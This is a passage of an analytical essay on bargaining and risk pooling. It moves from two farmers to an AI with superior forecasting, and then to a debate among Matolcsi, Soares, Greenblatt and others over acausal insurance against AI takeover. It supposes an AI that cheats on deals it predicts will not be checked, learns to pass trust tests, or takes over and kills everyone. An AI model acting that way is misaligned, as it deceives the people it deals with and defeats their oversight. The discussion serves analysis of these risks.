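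One simple response is to be updateless about observations but accept the results of calculations. An agent that did this would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still honour the farmers' pool after seeing the coin. It would refuse to pay Omega if it had calculated that the digit was the wrong one, but this may not matter much if such games are rare. It could also sign an enforceable contract before doing a calculation it expected to matter.

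This rule would still leave an agent open to exploitation. Much of what Ada can learn about Bo comes from thinking about how he reasons, which is partly calculation. If she works out that he will never give way and then responds as well as she can, he gains by being stubborn, as in Chicken. The line between observation and calculation is also less clear in practice than it seems. When Ada reads the digit on a computer screen, for example, she observes the result of a calculation she has not done herself.

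## Bargaining with an agent that knows far more

When Bo suspected Ada of looking at the coin, he knew what information she might have, so he could ask a neighbour to lock the coin away or ask Ada how accurate her forecast was. Suppose Ada leaves her farm to an AI system that values grain as she does but knows far more than any person. Bo can't guard against its knowledge so easily, because he doesn't know what it might have worked out.

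The AI could have better weather forecasts than Bo. It could also have finished calculations that would take him a lifetime, such as how the whole valley will drain after a storm. Bo may own a map with all the facts needed for that calculation, so he couldn't accuse the AI of hiding anything.

The AI may also be able to predict Bo. If it knows that he would accept any guaranteed amount above 56.25 sacks, it can offer him 57 and keep the other 68. He gains only slightly from that deal. He has more to fear from an AI that can predict when he will be careless. Ada gains from a secret look only if Bo's chance of catching her is below about 0.72, so he can trust her if he catches 80% of cheats and she can't tell in advance which ones he will catch. An AI that knows which deals he will check will cheat on the other 20%, and his expected utility falls from 7.906 to 7.615. He can prevent this by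 choosing which deals to check with dice, rolled after the AI has decided whether to cheat.

### How good AI forecasts are

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting website Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

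In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. But some sceptics have changed their minds, including De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company. He had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he said they were close.

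In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI at least as good as top humans at traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He thinks it is less clear how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how the result would affect the stock market. Bargaining involves many conditional questions, because each side wants to know what will happen if it signs.

AI has also made forecasts much cheaper. In Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a system spent five minutes and $8 estimating the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040, and it cited 212 sources. A team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged thousands of dollars. A high enough price deterred Ada from taking a secret look, but $8 is too little to deter her, so Bo loses that protection.

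However, Bo can buy the same forecast for $8, and both sides can then share the remaining risk. The AI has an advantage over Bo only if it has information or abilities that he can't buy.

Nobody yet knows how far AI will surpass people at forecasting. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes a prediction by the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not do much better than trained people at predicting events such as elections. They think chance causes most of the remaining errors. Alexander has found no decisive argument against this and expects the answer to be clear within two years.

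Some events are hard for any agent to predict, however intelligent it is. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow quickly. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by only about 20 days. An AI may therefore know little more than Bo about the weather six months from now. It can't predict when a radioactive atom will decay, because the timing is truly random. But many of the risks people want to share, such as the result of a lawsuit or a technology race, depend on hidden facts and other people's plans, and superior knowledge could matter most for these risks.

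### Why Bo should worry when it says yes

Bo found acceptable terms when he knew how accurate Ada's forecast was. Now suppose the AI's forecast could have any accuracy from 50% to 100%, and Bo considers every level equally likely.

With full pooling, the AI signs whichever outcome it forecasts if its accuracy is below 58%, which Bo thinks has a 16% chance of being true. Otherwise, it signs only when it expects tails, the outcome in which Bo has to pay. Signing after the AI has agreed lowers Bo's expected utility by about 0.64, so he should refuse.

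Smaller transfers on better terms can still help Bo. Suppose the AI pays him 4 sacks on heads and he pays only 2 on tails. The AI will sign if it expects tails, and on average its forecast will be right three-quarters of the time. Bo's utility rises by 0.385 a quarter of the time and falls by 0.101 otherwise, for an average gain of about 0.02. So he can assume that the AI signs only because it expects tails and still gain a little on average, provided that its forecast might be wrong.

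The AI is more dangerous if it can choose which deal to offer. Suppose the two farms face 20 separate risks, each like the coin toss, and the AI already knows how one of them will turn out. If Bo picks a risk at random and proposes to pool it, the chance that the AI knows the outcome is only 5%, well below the 28% at which he would have to refuse. But if the AI makes the proposal, it will choose the risk it knows about whenever the outcome will be in its favour, which is half the time. Signing would then lower Bo's expected utility by 0.844. If the AI knew the outcomes of five risks, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of them favoured it.

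Bo should therefore choose the risk himself and be most suspicious of deals he would never have thought of. If the AI turns down a fair pool, he can also infer that Ada's farm will probably have a good year, and prepare for a flood.

### Trades that survive

Some deals work even when one side already knows the outcome. Suppose Bo has a fleece that is worth 2 sacks to him in any weather and 4 to the AI. If he sells it for 3, he gains one sack whether the year is wet or dry. Because he gains in every outcome, he also gains on average, whatever the odds, so he can accept the trade without asking what the AI knows about the weather.

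The AI might predict that he would accept 2.1 sacks and so offer him no more than that, which would still leave him slightly better off. Knowing more can let one party take most of the benefit from such a trade without destroying the trade.

Bo does have to consider every outcome that matters. Suppose the AI offers him 2,000 sacks of grain for his valley, more than he could ever earn by farming it, in any weather. If the AI has worked out from old maps that there is silver under the valley, Bo would still be selling it for far less than it is worth. An outcome he has never thought of can turn a trade that looks safe into one like the sale of Akerlof's used cars.

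Bo might also try to combine a safe trade with insurance, as in the example of the pool that came with a mill. A human neighbour who had seen heads might still pay him 37.5 sacks to keep his help at harvest. A much more capable agent may not need anything from him worth that much.

### When both sides are superintelligent

If two superintelligences had the same information, neither would have to worry that the other knew more. But both might predict the outcome, and then they would have no risk left to share.

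Scott Alexander has discussed what two such AIs might do if they met in space, where one wants to turn everything into paperclips and the other into thumbtacks. He suggests that they could merge into a single AI that pursues both goals, in proportion to each one's chance of winning a war. Fighting would destroy resources and leave the winner weaker against anyone else. The merged AI could also use each resource for whichever product it suited best.

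Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, a war between the paperclip AI and its rival would destroy 200, and the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning. If they fight, the paperclip AI can expect 480 units and its rival 320. If they merge and divide the resources 60–40, they get 600 and 400.

Alexander adds that both AIs might be able to predict who would win, which would make fighting pointless. That knowledge would also change the terms of a merger. If both are certain that the paperclip AI would win, it won't accept 600 units, because it can get 800 by fighting. It might still agree to take 900 and leave its rival 100. Merging saves the 200 units that war would destroy, whoever would win, so both AIs can still gain from it, but the weaker AI loses its insurance against being the weaker one.

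Alexander suggests that the strong might still give the weak more than the weak could get through their own strength. As in counterfactual mugging, a powerful AI would give generously because it could have been the weak one.

### Insuring civilisations against their own AI

Matolcsi proposes something similar for civilisations that build advanced AI. Some may keep control of it, while in others it may take over and kill everyone. A civilisation that keeps control would run many simulations of societies about to build such an AI. Suppose an AI took over a simulated world but, before trying to find out whether that world was real, bound itself never to harm the people on Earth. The civilisation would then reward it with ten real planets.

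An AI that had taken over a real world couldn't tell whether that world was real or simulated. It would give up one planet by sparing Earth if the world was real, and gain ten if the world was simulated. An AI that wanted only planets should spare Earth if it thought the chance that it was in a simulation was more than 1 in 11.

Matolcsi considers this an acausal trade. People in worlds where humanity succeeds would give something up so that people in worlds where it fails could survive. It works like the farmers' pool, except that the lucky and unlucky parties can never meet.

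Commenters on the post disagreed about whether simulations helped. Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI that had taken over could run simulations of its own. It could run enough of them to reassure its younger self that human simulators were unlikely to be watching. Nate Soares argued that the number of simulations wouldn't matter to an AI that cared about the whole of reality, because it would only ask how much it was being offered. If humanity succeeds in one world out of X and pays a share 1/Y of its resources there, the offer is worth

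1 / (X × Y)

of a universe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, supposed that sparing humanity would cost an AI less than a hundred-millionth of its universe. On that figure, a payment of one millionth would be enough if at least about one world in 100 succeeded.

Soares was thinking of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world constantly splits into branches with different histories. He doubts that humanity succeeds in so many of them. People who give humanity a 20% chance of success may just not know whether it will succeed, which doesn't mean that it will succeed in 20% of the branches that start from today. If success would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, humanity would succeed in only about one branch in 4 × 10²². The survivors would struggle to buy a single star for the other branches, even if they paid everything they had.

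A pool of only close copies of humanity might therefore provide very little insurance, because nearly all of them would share the same fate. Greenblatt suggested a wider pool that includes alien civilisations.

He imagined three planets, each with an independent 50% chance that its own AI will take over. The inhabitants would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. They agree that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs on the others to leave the inhabitants alive. Everyone then survives unless all three planets lose control, so the risk of death on each planet falls from 50% to 12.5%. A planet that wouldn't have paid gets no protection.

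### Whether the competent would join

Soares accepted that the three planets might make this deal if they had no other options. But he thought the more competent ones would soon work out that they were safer than the rest. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat who wants to join other people's insurance pool against cancer. They may give him charity but won't insure him on equal terms.

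The planets face the same problem as the farmers. If they can work out each other's chances, the safe ones will refuse the deal, as Ada does when both farmers have seen heads. If each can work out only its own chances, the safe ones will still leave, and the pool will attract the doomed ones, which will have nothing to contribute.

Greenblatt replied that all three would want to sign before thinking any further. Suppose each planet's inhabitants could think for a while and find out that their risk was either 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. Until they do, they don't know whether theirs is one of the competent planets, and they would rather have the deal. Similarly, the smoker could have joined the pool at age ten, before he started smoking.

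He compared this to the version of counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of pi, where he expects an updateless agent to pay. He also said that humanity could form a pool with civilisations that seemed equally likely to fail, rather than having to fool more competent ones into joining. He thought it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of the pool would lose control, even if the risk looked like 85%.

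His figures allow for that. If one civilisation in 1,000 survives, it has to rescue 999 others. At a hundred-millionth of a universe each, the rescues would take about one part in 100,000 of its resources, much less than the thousandth that his imagined aliens were willing to give up.

But Soares thought the failures might be highly correlated. Controlling an advanced AI could be so hard that no civilisation like ours manages it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Greenblatt's three planets share the same fate, and otherwise their risks are independent. The deal then lowers each planet's risk from 50% to only about 46%. Adding more planets of the same kind would hardly help, much as farmers gain nothing from pooling if their harvests always match.

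Greenblatt is right that everyone would want to sign a risk-sharing deal early, provided that the planets' fates differ enough. But the civilisations haven't signed anything, and his argument works only if the survivors act as though they had.

### When it is worth ignoring what you know

Soares describes such a deal as an offer to pay an agent if its decision doesn't depend on some fact X. The agent may know X, but it must not base its decision on it. He doesn't think that keeping the deal depends on a promise made before the agent learned X. He proposed that the agent should accept if it judges, without relying on X, that the payment is worth more than what it could gain by using X.

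Ada passes this test easily. Bo's pool raises her expected utility by 0.406, and he only needs her decision to sign not to depend on the coin, so she can use what she has seen for everything else. Suppose instead that his terms barred her from using it at all, and that using it would let her hire workers at a better time. She should still accept if the better timing would raise her expected utility by 0.2, but refuse if it would raise it by 0.6.

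For a civilisation, X is its own competence. Soares thought this was so closely tied to its ability to reason that ignoring it would mean thinking badly on purpose. He compared Greenblatt's insurance to a contract that is "void if you read the fine print". A competent civilisation would be right to suspect a trick, and could probably find better insurance by thinking harder. For example, if it worried that a few of its own rogues might launch an AI too early, it could try to work out what that particular AI would want and make a deal with it directly.

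James Faville, another commenter, answered under Matolcsi's post that humanity wouldn't be the one making the trade. People today can't rescue aliens or tell what aliens would do. If humanity kept control of its AI, the AI would trade later on humanity's behalf. Faville argues that such an AI could reason well while ignoring how competent its makers had been. Their competence would affect their chances of success, but it would have no more bearing on how the AI thinks than a distant digit of pi.

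He specified that the AI could use the physical history of another civilisation up to roughly humanity's current stage, but would ignore certain logical facts about which kinds of civilisation end up with which kinds of AI. Without those facts, the AI couldn't tell from the history whether that civilisation had succeeded. Faville guessed that if AI took over and nothing requiring fewer resources saved humanity, there would be a 30% chance that some insurance trade of this sort would save it to a substantial extent.

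His answer addresses the objection that the partners would have to reason badly, but not the risk that they all fail together. It also requires an AI that can be updateless about logical facts, and Soares noted that nobody has a good account of how this would work. Armstrong's argument about insurance against never having existed applies here too, because the successful civilisation's AI knows from the start that it is on the side that has to give something up.

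### Finding the right AI to pay

A civilisation that wants to keep its side of the deal also has to know what the AI that destroyed its partner wanted. Soares argued that the value of what it gives halves with every bit of information it lacks about that AI's goals. If a million different AIs seem equally likely, the actual one can expect about a millionth of the total.

Matolcsi answered with an example involving only two AIs, one in a simulation and one in the real world. One wants paperclips and the other corkscrews. Each knows that if it is generous, it will lose a planet if it is real and gain ten if it is simulated. Neither can tell which it is, so both should be generous, even though the simulators never guessed what the real AI was like.

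Soares replied that the example leaves out what an AI could infer from facts about itself. It could ask whether it is the sort of AI that would really arise, or one that a simulator would have had to guess at. If there are very many possible guesses, any particular AI is much more likely to be real than simulated, so it has little reason to spare anyone. Matolcsi doubted that a young AI could know better than a superintelligent simulator what real AIs were like. They disagree about which side knows more, and this matters because the scheme works only if the simulator knows enough to keep the AI uncertain.

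### What commitments and checks could add

Matolcsi wanted to commit now to paying for such simulations if he lives to see a good future. Buck, a commenter, advised him to promise only to think carefully about it when the time came, because trades of this kind could be dangerous. If Dai is right that people can't bind their future selves just by declaring what they will do, an AI that takes over can't be sure that successful humans would pay for the simulations.

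Matolcsi argued that he would be asking very little of his future self. He compared himself to a child who solemnly promises to spend one part in 100 million of any later fortune on toys, and who might well keep the promise. Dai answered that a rich adult today would hardly miss the sum, because extra money benefits people less as they get richer, but that people in the far future who valued every planet equally would mind giving some away much more.

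Bo has a similar problem with Ada's AI, but he may be able to test it before he signs. Suppose half the AIs he could meet would cheat, and every honest one passes the test. Full pooling is worth it to him if fewer than 28% of the AIs that pass are cheats, so the test has to catch at least about 61% of the cheats. But a cheating AI that understands the test better than he does might learn to pass it.

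Soares argues that a bargain like this works only if people's decision to trust an AI depends on what it will do later. If people can't tell a dishonest AI from an honest one, the dishonest AI will get the same deal and then break it. He also thinks that anyone who understood an AI's mind well enough to rule this out could probably build a trustworthy AI instead, and wouldn't need the bargain.

Bo doesn't need to know what the AI is thinking if he uses the same safeguards as with Ada. He signs before any forecast is useful, and a neighbour holds a deposit from each side. This works only if the neighbour is strong enough to keep the AI's grain, and nobody would be if the AI had already taken over the world.
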